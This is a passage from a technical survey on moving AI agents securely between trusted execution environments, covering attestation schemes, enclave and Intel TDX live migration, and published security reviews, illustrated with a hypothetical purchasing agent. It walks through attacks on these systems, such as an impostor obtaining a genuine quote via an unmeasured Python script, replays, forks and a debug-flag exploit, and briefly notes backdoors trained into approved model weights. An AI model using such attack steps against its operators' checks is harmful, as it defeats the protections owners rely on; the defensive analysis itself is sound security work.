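Chen and Zhang's MAGE, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, avoids the circle by using the way SHA-256 works. This hash function reads its input in blocks of 64 bytes and updates a 256-bit running state after each block. Anyone who has the state after the first part of a message, and the length of that part, can finish the hash without seeing the first part. MAGE works in three steps:

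1. The developers compute the running states s₁ and s₂ after C₁ and C₂.
2. They add the same final page T to both programs. T contains s₁ and s₂, together with the length and position data needed to continue each hash.
3. When program 1 needs program 2's measurement, it reads s₂ from its own copy of T and continues the hash over T. Program 2 does the same with s₁.

This works because s₁ and s₂ do not depend on T. Each entry takes 48 bytes, so a 4-kilobyte page holds entries for 85 programs. Computing one measurement took about 21.7 microseconds on a laptop. T must load last, which requires a modified loader. Chen and Zhang also describe a slower variant that works with the standard loader.

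MAGE does not support updates. If one program changes, T changes, and the developers must rebuild every program in the group. Chen and Zhang intend this, because they think a new version deserves a new inspection. This is a serious limit for a long-running agent, because the predecessor is already running when the developer writes its successor, so its copy of T cannot contain the successor's running state. The successor does not have this problem, since it can contain the predecessor's finished measurement. MAGE is better suited to programs released together, such as an agent and the helper enclaves that transfer its state.

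To handle upgrades, the developer puts the company's public key into both programs, and the company signs a separate policy document listing the measurements it accepts. The company can then add next year's version without changing either program. Chen and Zhang avoid such arrangements, which add a trusted party, but that objection is weak here because the company already owns the agent. However, anyone who steals the company's signing key can approve any code. The company must also decide who may change the document once the predecessor is gone.

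### One identity for many instances

Two copies of the same service can have different measurements for reasons that do not affect security, such as how much memory each gets. *Using Recursive Attestation to Scale Trust in Modern Heterogeneous Cloud Architectures* (Jing, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) proposes abstract service identities to deal with this. An infrastructure agent checks each machine's hardware and system software against a general policy. A deployment agent inside the TEE then decrypts the customer's deployment request and hashes selected fields of it, including the configuration files and listed environment variables. Equivalent copies get the same identity, whichever processor they run on.

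This would let the purchasing company use one reference value for its successor on both Intel and AMD machines. It would not help with upgrades, because copies that share an identity also run the same version.

The identity leaves out any environment variable that is not on the list. It also leaves out command-line arguments, because their order can vary. If the agent takes its spending limit from a command-line argument, the operator can raise the limit without changing the identity. Jing and colleagues leave it to whoever relies on the identity to ensure that the selected fields cover everything that affects behaviour.

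In their tests, the median time to start a process rose from 17,731 to 17,988 microseconds, and the increase stayed below 3% throughout. They had built the deployment agent but not yet the infrastructure agent, so these figures exclude the time needed to check the machine.

### What a launch measurement misses

All these rules compare launch measurements, but much of what decides an AI agent's behaviour usually arrives after launch.

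| Part | How it usually arrives | What a hash of it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts and libraries | Loaded from disk after launch | Flaws in the approved code |
| Model weights | Loaded from disk into GPU memory | How the model behaves |
| Adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model) | Loaded with the model | How they change its behaviour |
| System prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | Read from a file | Whether the model follows them |
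| Tool definitions | Read from a file or sent by the tool's server | What the server does when called |
| Configuration | Files, arguments and environment variables | Whether the settings are sensible |
| GPU firmware | Already on the GPU | Flaws in the approved version |

*SinClave* (Gregor, Krahn and colleagues, 2023) shows how an incomplete measurement defeats attestation. It argues that a measurement must be complete, covering everything that determines the program's behaviour, and fresh, reflecting its current behaviour. A nonce makes the quote fresh but not the measurement inside it, which still describes the enclave at launch.

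They attacked SCONE and SGX-LKL, two frameworks that run existing programs inside enclaves. In SCONE, every Python program that uses the same interpreter has the same measurement, because the script comes from the file system. Many agents are Python programs, so the attack carries over easily to the purchasing agent:

1. On machine B, the operator starts the approved interpreter in a genuine enclave and has it load a script of the operator's own. The script requests quotes containing whatever report data the operator chooses.
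2. Outside the enclave, an impostor program answers the predecessor with its own value Z, as in the relay attack.
3. The impostor computes the hash that the predecessor expects, with Z in it, and has the script obtain a quote that contains this hash.
4. The quote passes all of the predecessor's checks, and the predecessor sends the agent's signing key to the impostor.

Binding the quote to the connection does not help, because the attacker controls what the genuine enclave puts in the report data. For SCONE, the attack needed only 109 lines of code for the script and its helper module and 75 for the impostor. Gregor and colleagues say that AMD SEV and Intel TDX have a similar weakness when a virtual machine loads data or libraries from its host after the boot measurements.

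Building every library and script into the initial image would close the gap, but this takes a lot of work for large libraries such as TensorFlow. Gregor and colleagues instead make each enclave a singleton. The verifier issues a token, and the software that starts the enclave adds a page containing the token and the verifier's identity. The measurement covers that page, and the enclave accepts its configuration only from that verifier. The verifier computes the expected measurement for each token and accepts the token only once, so an enclave that the operator has already configured cannot pass as a new one. Gregor and colleagues also measure the file system and the configuration. The overhead in real applications ranged from 1.03% to 13.2%.

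The same reasoning applies to the policy key in the previous design. If the successor reads the company's public key from an unmeasured file, the operator can substitute its own key and sign its own list of approved versions. SGX-LKL had this kind of flaw. It accepted configuration only from a trusted user, but took that user's key from a start-up command that the attacker could intercept.

### Measuring the GPU and the model

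Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), but a confidential virtual machine protects only the main processor's memory. An operator could therefore read or alter the weights and prompts in an ordinary GPU's memory. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode that also protects the GPU's memory. The GPU produces signed evidence of its identity, its firmware version and its support for confidential computing. Software in the virtual machine checks this evidence and opens an encrypted channel to the GPU using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices. The GPU then rejects requests from outside the channel.

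This evidence does not identify the model, so software in the virtual machine must also hash the weights. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, combine these measurements in a system called Omega. It runs several agents and their model in one confidential virtual machine on AMD SEV-SNP, with an H100 attached. Its design builds up the evidence in layers:

1. The processor measures a small trusted monitor at launch.
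2. As the firmware and system software load, Omega measures them and compares the results with reference values inside the monitor. If any differ, the boot stops.
3. The system software checks the GPU's evidence. It puts a hash of that evidence into the processor's quote, together with the user's nonce and a hash of its Diffie-Hellman value.
4. When an agent first runs, Omega hashes its code, model weights, adapters and policy, and keeps the hashes in protected memory.
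5. For each later request, it hashes only the input, the user's policy and the result, and adds the stored hashes to its report.

The processor's quote includes the GPU's evidence so that the operator can't pair a genuine quote from machine B with evidence from a sound GPU elsewhere. Bodea and colleagues call the method differential attestation because each report requires new hashes only for the parts that are new.

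| What Omega attests | Average time over 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Platform, including the GPU | 8.3 seconds |
| Model | 15.6 seconds |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds |
| Input and output of one request | About 0.2 seconds |

A hand-over would need the first three, which take about 25.5 seconds, though larger models should take longer to hash. Bodea and colleagues ran these tests without the trusted boot or the hardware privilege levels meant to keep agents away from the monitor, so the timings are informative but the tests do not show that the full chain of evidence works. They also proved the protocol's main properties with Tamarin, a tool for analysing security protocols, assuming that attestation of the processor and GPU works correctly.

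Bodea and colleagues list model attestation as a defence against backdoors in models. It stops the operator from swapping in a different model, but if the model's provider trained a backdoor into the approved weights, the hash will still match. For models that developers fine-tune often, the 2024 transparency framework suggests certifying the architecture instead of the weights. That is too weak for the purchasing agent, because weights retrained to favour one supplier would pass. The company could instead approve the large base model once and each new adapter separately.

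Separate hashes also keep the policy document short. With three program versions, two models and five sets of instructions, the company needs 10 reference values instead of one for each of the 30 combinations. But it would then accept all 30 combinations, including some that nobody has tested. For example, an old version of the program might enforce a spending limit in its code, while a new version reads the limit from the instructions. If the new version runs with old instructions that omit the limit, every hash is on the list but the agent has no spending limit. The document should therefore list permitted combinations as well as permitted parts.

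### Models that run at an outside provider

Omega hosts its own model. Many agents instead send their prompts to a model provider over the internet, and Forough and colleagues place such outside interfaces beyond the boundary that attestation covers. The purchasing agent's TEE can measure the provider's address, the certificate it expects and the model name it requests. It cannot measure the weights that produce the answer. If the provider replaces the model overnight, the agent's measurement stays the same, and even the equality rule accepts the successor. (Whether a different model makes it a different agent is a separate question.)

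The provider can fill this gap by running the model in a TEE. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe such a service, in which the provider registers a signed claim for each new version of the model and releases the key that decrypts the weights only to TEEs that have passed attestation. The purchasing agent could then check the model service much as the predecessor checks the successor, using reference values from the policy document. Outsiders still cannot examine secret weights, but a hash in a public log would at least let the company see when the model changes and whether other customers get the same one.

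Without such evidence, the company must rely on the provider's claim about which model the agent is using. It can depend less on the model by enforcing limits in measured code. Omega checks every tool call against a policy outside the agent's context, so a manipulated model cannot change that policy. The purchasing agent's program could similarly hold the signing key, never show it to the model, and refuse to sign any order that exceeds the remaining budget or goes to an unapproved supplier. A substituted model could still pick the worst approved supplier, and the provider would still see every price and contract that the agent includes in its prompts.

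## How is a running program's memory moved from one enclave to another?

Cloud operators routinely move running programs between machines, and the programs need no special code for this. The operating system pauses a program, copies its memory and processor registers to another machine, and resumes it there. This does not work for an enclave, because the operating system cannot read the enclave's memory.

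SGX lets the operating system move an enclave's pages to ordinary memory when space runs short, but the processor first encrypts them with a key that never leaves the chip. As with sealed data, machine B could not decrypt them. *CTR* (Nakatsuka, Ozturk and colleagues, 2022) reports that CRIU, a common Linux tool for saving and restoring processes, typically fails with an access violation when a process contains an enclave. Only code inside an enclave can read its memory, so the program on machine A must help to export its own state, and a fresh copy on machine B must load that state. Newer Intel and AMD hardware supports moving whole confidential virtual machines, but SGX has no such support, as *ConstMig* (Kumar, Panda and Sarangi, 2023) points out.

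### Pausing at a consistent point

Gu, Hua and colleagues described one of the first working designs in *Secure Live Migration of SGX Enclaves on Untrusted Cloud* (2017). Their development kit adds a control thread to every enclave, alongside the worker threads that do the program's normal work. When a move begins, the control thread copies out the enclave's memory. The workers must not change that memory during the copying, or the copy will mix old and new values. Suppose account A holds $5,000, account B is empty, and a worker transfers the $5,000 from A to B. If the control thread reads A before the transfer and B after it, the copy shows $5,000 in each account, and the successor starts with a total of $10,000 instead of $5,000.

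The control thread can't rely on the operating system to stop the workers, because a malicious one can report that it has stopped them and let them run. Gu and colleagues therefore stop them from inside the enclave:

1. The control thread sets a flag in the enclave's memory.
2. Each worker checks the flag when it enters the enclave. If the flag is set, the worker marks itself as waiting and loops without changing any memory. Regular interrupts make long-running workers check the flag too.
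3. Once every worker is either waiting or outside the enclave, the control thread hashes the memory, encrypts the memory and the hash with a random migration key, and writes the result to ordinary memory.
4. The host sends this encrypted copy to machine B and starts a fresh enclave there from the same program.
5. The control thread on machine A attests the new enclave, opens a single encrypted channel to it and sends the migration key.
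6. The flag on machine A stays set, so the workers there loop forever.

Migration also has to reproduce the processor's count of the interrupted contexts each thread has stacked up. No software can read or set this count directly, so the control thread works it out from a number the processor returns whenever a thread enters the enclave. On machine B, the untrusted host has to recreate the count by entering and interrupting the enclave the right number of times. The new control thread checks the result before it lets the workers continue.

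Step 6 is meant to prevent a fork. Gu and colleagues illustrate the danger with a mail server. A user drafts an email, removes Eve from the recipients and then sends it. If the operator copies the server just after the draft, it can pass the request to remove Eve to the old copy and the request to send the email to the new one, which still lists Eve. She receives the email even though the user saw confirmation that she had been removed. An operator with two copies of the purchasing agent could similarly pass an order's cancellation to one and have the other pay for the order.

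In tests on two laptops, a virtual machine with 64 enclaves took 4.7% longer to move than one running the same programs without enclaves, and its pause was 3 milliseconds longer. But these enclaves were tiny, and the test of how fast they could export their state produced only 20 kilobytes of output.

Nakatsuka and colleagues object that waiting for a safe point doesn't suit tools such as CRIU, which are designed to pause a process at any moment. Their design interrupts the enclave at whatever point it has reached. The export code then uses a separate stack and heap so it doesn't change the state it is saving.

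An AI agent needs this less, because it works in short actions with pauses between them. *TenonAgent* discards an agent's sandbox only between actions, after the current action and every process it started have ended and the controller has recorded the outcome. The same rule would suit a hand-over, and the pauses should give plenty of chances to apply it. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, examined one day of records from a commercial coding agent, covering 35,037 sessions. The median session was working for only 20% of its lifetime, and most of the pauses lasted between 1 and 10 minutes.

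### When does the old copy stop for good?

The operator can drop any message between the two machines, so one side always has to act without knowing whether its last message arrived. Every design therefore risks leaving either no running instance or two.

Gu and colleagues accept the risk that no running copy will remain, but keep it small by sending the migration key last. If the move fails before the key is sent, the source deletes the key, which makes the exported copy useless, and resumes running. Once the source has sent the key, it never resumes.

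The drawback is that the program is paused while all its memory crosses the network. Kumar and colleagues measured pauses of about 8 seconds for a 1-gigabyte enclave and 160 seconds for a 20-gigabyte one. Their 1-gigabit network takes almost exactly that long to carry the data, so a faster network would shorten the pause a lot. Their system, ConstMig, sends the key early, resumes the program on the destination almost at once and fetches the remaining pages in the background. This cut the downtime by 77–96% in their tests. However, once the destination has confirmed that it has the key, the source cannot resume, even though it still holds most of the memory. If the destination then crashes, the program is lost. ConstMig is therefore a poor choice for the purchasing agent, which can easily tolerate a pause of a few minutes but not the loss of its signing key.

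Keyfort, the toolkit by Wilde and colleagues, keeps the source for longer. The source pauses, but its machine destroys it only after the destination has restored the state and reported success. The source's machine then tells the destination to start work. If that message gets lost, neither copy runs, and the source's machine alerts whoever ordered the move. Wilde and colleagues also considered keeping the source until the destination had confirmed that it was running. That would allow automatic recovery, but both copies might run for a while. On two small circuit boards with a network delay of about 30 milliseconds, a move took up to 1.5 seconds for 16 kilobytes of state and 4.5 seconds for 1 megabyte.

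### TALOS: checking the restored program first

TALOS, described in *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues, 2025), goes further and has the source check how the program was restored before it shuts down the original. The researchers list the delegation of tasks to autonomous AI agents as one reason for building TALOS, but they did not test it on an agent. Each machine runs a migration service inside a TEE, and a server called the orchestrator enrols the machines in advance.

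**Enrolment (once per machine)**

1. The migration service generates a key pair. The orchestrator checks the service's configuration and signs its public key.
2. The orchestrator gives the service a reference graph for each program it may move. The graph shows which system calls (requests to the operating system, such as opening a file) the program makes while it reloads its state, and in what order.
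3. The service sets up a registry that lists programs by measurement and shows whether each one is running.

**Export**

4. Machine B's service asks for the program. It sends its public key, its certificate and a signature over the program's measurement. Machine A's service checks all three and confirms that the program is running.
5. Machine A's service combines its own private key with B's public key by Diffie-Hellman and derives a shared secret K.
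6. The program pauses and writes out its changing state: its working memory, list of open files, keys and counter values. It seals this state to the developer's identity, and the service unseals it.
7. The service encrypts the state with K and computes an authentication code, M = HMAC(K, state). HMAC is a hash that only someone with the key can compute.
8. It also computes R = H(symbols ‖ segments ‖ call graph), a hash of the program's functions, its layout in memory and the reference graph. It keeps R and sends B the encrypted state, M, a nonce *n* and its own certificate and public key.

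**Verifiable import**

9. Machine B's service checks the certificate, derives the same K, decrypts the state and recomputes M. If M matches, it seals the state locally and launches the program.
10. While the program reloads its state, the service records its system calls and reads its layout in memory. From these it computes R′ in the same way as R.
11. The service replies with HMAC(K, R′ ‖ *n*) and marks the program as running.

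**Verification**

12. Machine A's service computes HMAC(K, R ‖ *n*). If this equals the reply, it shuts down the original and updates its registry.

Machine B can therefore tell from M that the state arrived unaltered. Machine A can tell from the reply that the expected program reloaded in the expected way, and the nonce stops the operator from reusing an old reply.

Vasileaidis and colleagues tested TALOS on an Intel server with SGX and Gramine, a software layer that lets ordinary programs run inside enclaves. They added about 30 lines of code to Gramine and ran 1,000 tests for each type of application. They claim that a complete move takes about 550 milliseconds, but their own table of phases does not support this:

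| Phase | Average time |
|---|---|
| Export | 259 ms |
| Verifiable import | 462 ms |
| Verification | 86 ms |
| Sum | 807 ms |

The prototype does not run independent steps in parallel, so overlap is unlikely to explain the gap. Import and verification alone add up to 548 milliseconds, so the claimed figure may leave out the export. The detailed timings also contain an error, since the average for checking machine A's certificate (59 milliseconds) is higher than the maximum (45 milliseconds). Either total would be fast enough for a move every few weeks, but the inconsistencies are a reason not to rely on the exact figures. TALOS took about twice as long as rsync, a standard file-copying tool, in a comparison that excluded network delays.

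They also adapted TALOS to Keystone, an open-source TEE for RISC-V processors, but reported timings only for the checks on the restored program. Recording system calls added 1.57% to the running time in the most complex case. Reading the memory layout took 868 milliseconds on a small board, compared with 52 milliseconds on the Intel server.

### Gaps in TALOS's protection

During enrolment, the orchestrator decides which machines may receive programs, so anyone who controls it can enrol a machine of their own and receive the agent's state. The purchasing company would therefore have to run the orchestrator itself. Vasileaidis and colleagues write that migration does not rely on a trusted third party, but this is true only after enrolment. In their published algorithm, machine A checks only the certificate from enrolment and does not request a fresh quote, so it would still send the state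 even if researchers had since found a serious flaw in B's firmware.

The shared secret K also has a weakness, because it depends only on the two services' certified keys, so the same two machines derive the same K for every move. M covers the state but not the nonce. The operator could therefore save everything machine A sends in one move and resend it to machine B months later. The old state would decrypt correctly and match M, and B would launch it. B's registry might prevent this, but only while a newer copy is running on B. The published security analysis considers replays, but it counts an attack as successful only if the source accepts the old messages. Using fresh Diffie-Hellman values for each move, as in the earlier attestation handshake, would prevent this attack.

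The operator can also block B's reply in step 11. The published algorithms don't specify what machine A does if no reply comes. If A resumes the original after a while, both copies may run, because the algorithms don't make the copy on B wait for A's permission. Keyfort's final message prevents this.

Suppose the company runs two agents from the same approved program, one buying for its factory and the other for its offices. They have the same measurement, so the TALOS registry cannot tell them apart. If the factory's agent is already running on machine B, the rule of one instance per measurement keeps the office agent out. Keyfort has the same default, but lets a program declare a higher limit. With a limit of two, the count alone would not reveal an operator who ran the factory's agent twice and the office agent not at all. A registry of the agents' own public keys would distinguish them.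 (Preventing second copies in general also takes counters, which come later.)

The system-call check covers only the reloading of the state, because recording ends at a predefined call that signals that the state is back in memory. Even a permanent check would miss most of what could go wrong with an AI agent. For example, an order to a fraudulent supplier uses the same system calls as an order to an honest one and differs only in the data sent.

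R′ also leaves out the restored data, so the reply gives machine A only indirect evidence that the program loaded the state it was given. Adding a hash of the loaded state to the reply would give direct evidence. R does cover the program's functions and layout, so a patched version would fail the check in step 12. As with Keyfort, moving and upgrading take two separate steps.

### Which parts of an agent have to move

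These designs carry a program's working memory, but much of what an AI agent holds in memory can be rebuilt. Chang and colleagues ran ten agent applications and separated state whose loss would break the agent's work from memory that the agent can recompute or needs only briefly.

| Part of the agent | Measured size | At the hand-over |
|---|---|---|
| Working text: instructions, conversation, tool results | 166,721 tokens at the end of one long session | Move |
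| A search agent's database for one session | Median 7.4 MB, with some above 49 MB | Move |
| Model cache: saved calculations about text the model has already read | Up to 11 GB per session | Rebuild from the working text |
| Memory in use while commands run | Median peak 0.8 GB, highest peak 28 GB | Wait until the command ends |
| Model weights | Not measured | Load from disk and check their hash |
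| Task queue and keys | Not measured, but normally small | Move |

At roughly four characters per token, 166,721 tokens of text take up less than 1 megabyte. The model cache can be thousands of times larger, but the model can recompute all of it from the text. Recomputing it takes time and money, but agents already do so often. The commercial service that Chang and colleagues studied deleted cache entries after 5 minutes, and 59.4% of its coding sessions lost their cache at least once.

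The 28-gigabyte peak occurred while an agent was compiling and testing software. Chang and colleagues recommend saving the sandbox between steps, when most of that memory is no longer needed. A coding agent still has to keep its changed files and the software it has installed.

The purchasing agent's largest movable part is its memory. If each of its 1,048,576 records takes 1 kilobyte, the memory is about 1 gigabyte and would take about 8 seconds to send on the network that Kumar and colleagues used. The predecessor can send the encrypted records in advance while it keeps working. It then pauses and sends only the records that have changed since, the working text, the task queue and the keys. Together, these probably come to a few megabytes. The successor must then use Merkle trees to check that the records it received before and during the pause form one complete collection.

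Outside enclaves, there are faster ways to save an agent's whole sandbox. *DeltaBox* describes a system that copies only what has changed since the last save. It saves files and process memory together so they always match, with about 11 milliseconds of work per save. The system relies on the operating system to copy the process's memory, so it could not save an SGX enclave. It might work inside a confidential virtual machine, where the guest operating system is in the protected area.

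Some of the saved state needs checking before the successor uses it. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime for AI agents whose checkpoints include messages, permissions, information about tools, and actions that the model has proposed but not carried out. They leave out tasks that are still running and anything held by outside services. When a second process starts from a checkpoint, the runtime rechecks its permissions and removes any that have expired, have been revoked or allow only a limited number of uses. A successor should also check its permissions, so that it does not regain a one-time approval its predecessor has already used.

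The runtime also discards the proposed actions when it starts a second process. That works for a fork because the original can still carry them out. In a hand-over, however, the predecessor shuts down, so the successor must inherit its unfinished tasks and a record of which ones the predecessor had begun.

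## What happens when a whole confidential virtual machine is moved?

Most agents need a whole operating system. The purchasing agent might run a Python interpreter, a database and a web browser, and exporting the state of each would take a lot of code. Moving the entire confidential virtual machine avoids that work. The platform copies the machine's memory and processor registers, so commands and background services keep running after the move, and network connections usually remain open.

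Intel TDX does not notify software inside a virtual machine when the machine is moved, so the predecessor agent does not inspect or approve its successor. The company has to set the conditions for every future move before the agent starts.

### How Intel TDX moves a running machine

Intel calls a confidential virtual machine a trust domain, or TD. In an April draft of its *TD Migration* specification, Intel (2026) divides the work between three components on each machine:

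- The hypervisor, which belongs to the cloud operator, starts the move and carries the data.
- The TDX module is Intel's own software and runs in a protected mode of the processor. It encrypts and decrypts the state and enforces the order of the steps.
- The migration TD is a separate confidential virtual machine that checks the other machine and exchanges keys with it. Any vendor may write one.

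The virtual machine that moves (the guest) is passive throughout. A typical move goes as follows:

1. On machine A, the hypervisor creates the guest, marks it as migratable and binds a migration TD to it. It must do this before the guest's measurement is final, because the guest's quotes will contain both the migratable mark and a hash that identifies the migration TD.
2. When the operator later wants to move the guest, the hypervisor on machine B creates an empty guest and binds a migration TD to it.
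3. The two migration TDs check each other's quotes and agree on a key by Diffie-Hellman exchange. They also apply a migration policy, which can demand minimum firmware versions, certain processor features and particular versions of the other migration TD.
4. The TDX module on each machine generates a new session key. The migration TDs pass these keys across, so that each module can decrypt what the other encrypts.
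5. Machine A's module exports the settings that were final at launch, because some of them control how the memory moves.
6. The modules copy the guest's memory while the guest keeps working. The data travels in bundles, each with encrypted contents and a header that the hypervisors can read. An authentication code covers both.
7. The hypervisor on machine A pauses the guest, and the module stops it from running any further. The module then exports the processor registers, other state that changes while the guest runs, and any copied pages that have changed since.
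8. Machine A's module issues a start token, an authenticated message which states that the guest will not run on A.
9. Machine B's module accepts the token. The hypervisor there commits the move, and the guest resumes.
10. The hypervisor on machine A deletes the old guest.

Copying memory while it is in use can mix old and new values, the same danger that Gu and colleagues faced with enclaves. If the module copies the page that holds the agent's remaining budget of $40,000, and the agent then spends $15,000, the module must copy that page again. It can detect the change by blocking writes to each page before copying it, so that any attempt to write forces a new copy. Alternatively, it can let the guest write freely and rely on the processor to mark changed pages. Intel (2025) described this second method as unreleased in the September edition of its specification, and the April 2026 draft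 still does.

Several streams of bundles can run in parallel, so the old copy of the budget page might arrive after the new one and overwrite it. To prevent this, Intel divides the copying into epochs. A page can move only once per epoch, and machine B starts a new epoch only when it receives an epoch token from machine A. The headers also record each page's address and access rights, so the operator can't put a genuine page in the wrong place.

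Before machine A issues the start token, every page it has already copied must be up to date on B. Pages it has not yet copied may follow even after the guest has resumed. The pause is typically shorter than a network connection's timeout.

### Keeping only one copy running

After issuing the start token, machine A will run the guest again only if it receives an abort token from machine B confirming that the guest will not run there. B's module can issue an abort token only until B's hypervisor commits the move. The operator can stop the agent by withholding either token, but should not be able to get two running copies.

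The designs for single enclaves had to risk leaving either no running instance or two, and TDX risks leaving none. If machine B crashes after machine A has issued the start token, and B can no longer produce an abort token, the guest is lost. The purchasing company would then need a backup of the signing key or a way to replace the key.

The rule of one copy also depends on the migration TD. Intel warns that a migration TD must never send the same session key to two peers, because an operator might then be able to move one guest to two destinations. The TDX module generates a new key for each request, so a correct migration TD has no reason to reuse one, but a bug that caused reuse could allow the guest to be forked.

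New keys for each session also prevent the kind of replay that TALOS allows, because machine B cannot import an old recording once the key has changed.

### What the move leaves out

Intel's design requires both machines to be running during the move and does not support saving an image of the guest to load later. If the company wants nightly snapshots, software inside the guest has to make them, and the company must provide its own defence against rollback.

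The protected transfer covers the guest's private memory, processor state and settings, but not its disks. If the purchasing agent keeps its records on an encrypted disk, live migration does not stop the operator from attaching last week's copy of that disk on machine B. The hypervisor also copies any memory that the guest shares with it, and TDX does not protect that copy.

The TDX Connect extension lets a guest use devices such as GPUs as part of its protected environment, but the hypervisor must detach them before the pause. An agent that runs its own model on a GPU would therefore notice the move, and would have to check the new GPU's evidence and load the weights again. With this extension enabled, all the guest's private memory must also arrive before the guest resumes, which probably makes the pause longer.

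Live migration also leaves the successor with the same program, libraries and flaws as the predecessor, and it works only between compatible TDX machines. Upgrading the agent or moving it to AMD hardware still requires one of the transfers in which the agent exports its own state.

### Approval before launch

The company's main chance to control future moves comes when it checks the first quote. It can refuse to give the agent any secrets if the quote shows a migratable guest, or accept only a migration TD whose code and policy it has reviewed. TDX leaves the migration policy to whoever writes the migration TD.

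The hypervisor may supply part of the policy after the migration TD has started. Intel expects the migration TD to record such settings in run-time measurement registers. During binding, the hash in the guest's quotes can include or omit these registers, and Intel says it should include them. If the company approved a hash without them, the operator could supply a lax policy without changing the hash.

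After a move, the guest's quotes describe machine B's hardware and the migration TD on B. But Intel does not require anyone to request a new quote. The company could, for example, have its own server require a new quote every day before renewing the agent's access to the bank. This would reveal a move to a machine with old firmware, but only after the signing key had arrived there.

In a November draft, Intel (2025) proposes replacing the migration TD with an extension of the TDX module, which would check the other machine and exchange the keys. Before launch, the hypervisor would set a hash of the guest's migration policy, and that hash would appear in the guest's quotes. At each move, the hypervisor would supply the policy itself, and the module would reject it if the hash did not match. The company would have to judge a policy rather than a vendor's whole migration program.

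Nobody could change that policy during the guest's lifetime, which would stop the operator from loosening it but also stop the company from tightening it. If an agent starts in January under a policy that accepts a certain firmware version, and researchers find a serious flaw in that version in March, the operator could still move the agent to a machine running the flawed firmware. To change the policy, the company would have to start a new guest and transfer the agent's state into it. Intel has not committed to building the extension, and its list of TDX documents still shows it as under community review.

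AMD's SEV-SNP uses a similar arrangement. Its migration agent, which is not an AI agent, is a confidential virtual machine that the hypervisor associates with a guest at launch. The guest's attestation report contains an identifier for the migration agent, which determines where the guest may be moved. A guest's owner can also set a launch policy that forbids any migration agent. As with TDX, the owner has to evaluate the migration software in advance, and the program inside the guest cannot approve or refuse a particular move.

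### The migration service vouched for itself

TDX 1.5 added live migration. Hania, Villard and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel*, describe a four-month review of that version. The team studied the code and design documents and built an emulator, Cornelius, that runs the TDX module without TDX hardware. They considered 29 ways to attack the system and confirmed six vulnerabilities, four of them in live migration.

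The most instructive error was in the design. A guest's attestation data, including its measurement, moved with the guest, encrypted under session keys that the migration TDs handled. A dishonest migration TD could give those keys to the operator, who could then decrypt the data, change it and encrypt it again. A verifier checked whether a migration TD was honest by looking at its hash in the guest's quote, but a dishonest migration TD could help the operator change that hash too.

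An operator could therefore have given its own program the approved purchasing agent's recorded measurement. The TDX module would have issued genuine evidence for the false measurement, and the company's verifier would have accepted it and released the signing key. Owners who never allowed migration were also at risk. The module did not check on import that the arriving guest was migratable, so the forged data could imitate a non-migratable guest.

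Intel's fix removes the migration TD's hash from the transferred data. Machine B's module now calculates the hash from the migration TD bound to the guest on B. If that migration TD is untrustworthy, its hash appears in the guest's quotes and the verifier rejects it. A trustworthy migration TD checks its counterpart on machine A and does not exchange keys with an untrustworthy one. The module also rejects any arriving guest that is not migratable.

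The repair removes the circularity because one fact no longer depends on the migration TD being trustworthy. However, the guest's launch measurement is still passed from machine to machine. After five moves, a quote identifies the sixth machine and its migration TD, but the launch measurement in the quote has passed through the previous five machines and may be false if any of them was compromised. This is one reason Intel says that a migrated guest effectively has to trust "the whole migration pool" of machines.

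| Flaw in live migration | Repair | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| A dishonest migration TD could help to change the hash that identifies it | The destination's module calculates the hash | TDX 1.5.05 |
| The operator could replace an approved migration TD after launch | Intel removed the rebinding feature | TDX 1.5.05 |
| Rebinding did not update the hash in the guest's quotes | Intel removed the rebinding feature | TDX 1.5.05 |
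| The module used some imported values without checking them | New checks on import | TDX 1.5.01.02 |

Rebinding was a convenience that let a hypervisor reattach a migration TD after the TD's run-time measurements had changed. Rebinding recognised the TD by an identifier instead of its hash, and the reviewers found that an operator could alter that identifier through a migration. Hania and colleagues also note that the guest's quotes would have kept showing the old hash. A system for moving AI agents would have the same weakness if the owner could replace the helper that checks successors without the replacement appearing in later quotes.

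The missing checks on import are a more ordinary mistake. An authentication code proves that someone with the right key produced a value, but not that the value makes sense. In one case, the module expected a number from 0 to 3 and used the number it received to find a location in memory without checking that it was in that range. An agent's successor also needs to check that the values in authentic records make sense. If a bug in the predecessor wrote a negative price into the purchasing agent's memory, the price will still arrive with a valid code.

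### A guest that became readable on arrival

Google's engineers examined the same features with Intel's help over five months in 2025. Their report, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), states that the TDX module had grown by 34,862 lines of code since version 1.0. Live migration accounts for only part of this growth, but 8,034 of the lines define settings and state tables, including those that migration needs. Intel (2026) has since published a 157-page reference for the migration programming interface alone.

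The team had a real TDX machine to test on and used Google's Gemini model to help analyse the code. They found five vulnerabilities. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026), Intel's account of the project, reports another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements.

Four of the vulnerabilities could expose parts of the TDX module's own memory and scored between 4.1 and 4.4 out of 10 for severity. One of these, like the earlier missing checks, came from how the module read imported settings. The remaining vulnerability scored 7.9 and let a hostile hypervisor take over a guest completely.

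The flaw involved the debug flag, which lets the host read a guest's memory for testing. TDX does not allow a guest to be both migratable and debuggable, and the TDX module checked this when it imported the guest's attributes. Because importing takes time, the module let the hypervisor interrupt the import and resume it later. During an interruption, however, the module still treated the new guest as if its setup had not begun. It would therefore accept a command meant for building an ordinary guest, which could overwrite attributes the module had already checked. The module did not check them again when the import resumed.

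In this way, a guest could leave machine A as migratable and arrive on machine B as debuggable. Swidowski and colleagues describe a correctly configured guest that had passed attestation on an honest machine, had a trusted migration TD and held confidential data. The hypervisor on machine B could then read the key that decrypted the incoming bundles and use it to read the guest's entire memory. The purchasing company would lose the signing key in such an attack, even though both machines had genuine hardware and every check before the move had passed.

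A new quote from machine B would have shown the debug flag, but by then the operator could already have copied the signing key as it arrived. A single machine could also be both the source and the destination of the migration, so restricting the agent to one data centre, or even one machine, would not have helped as long as the guest could be migrated.

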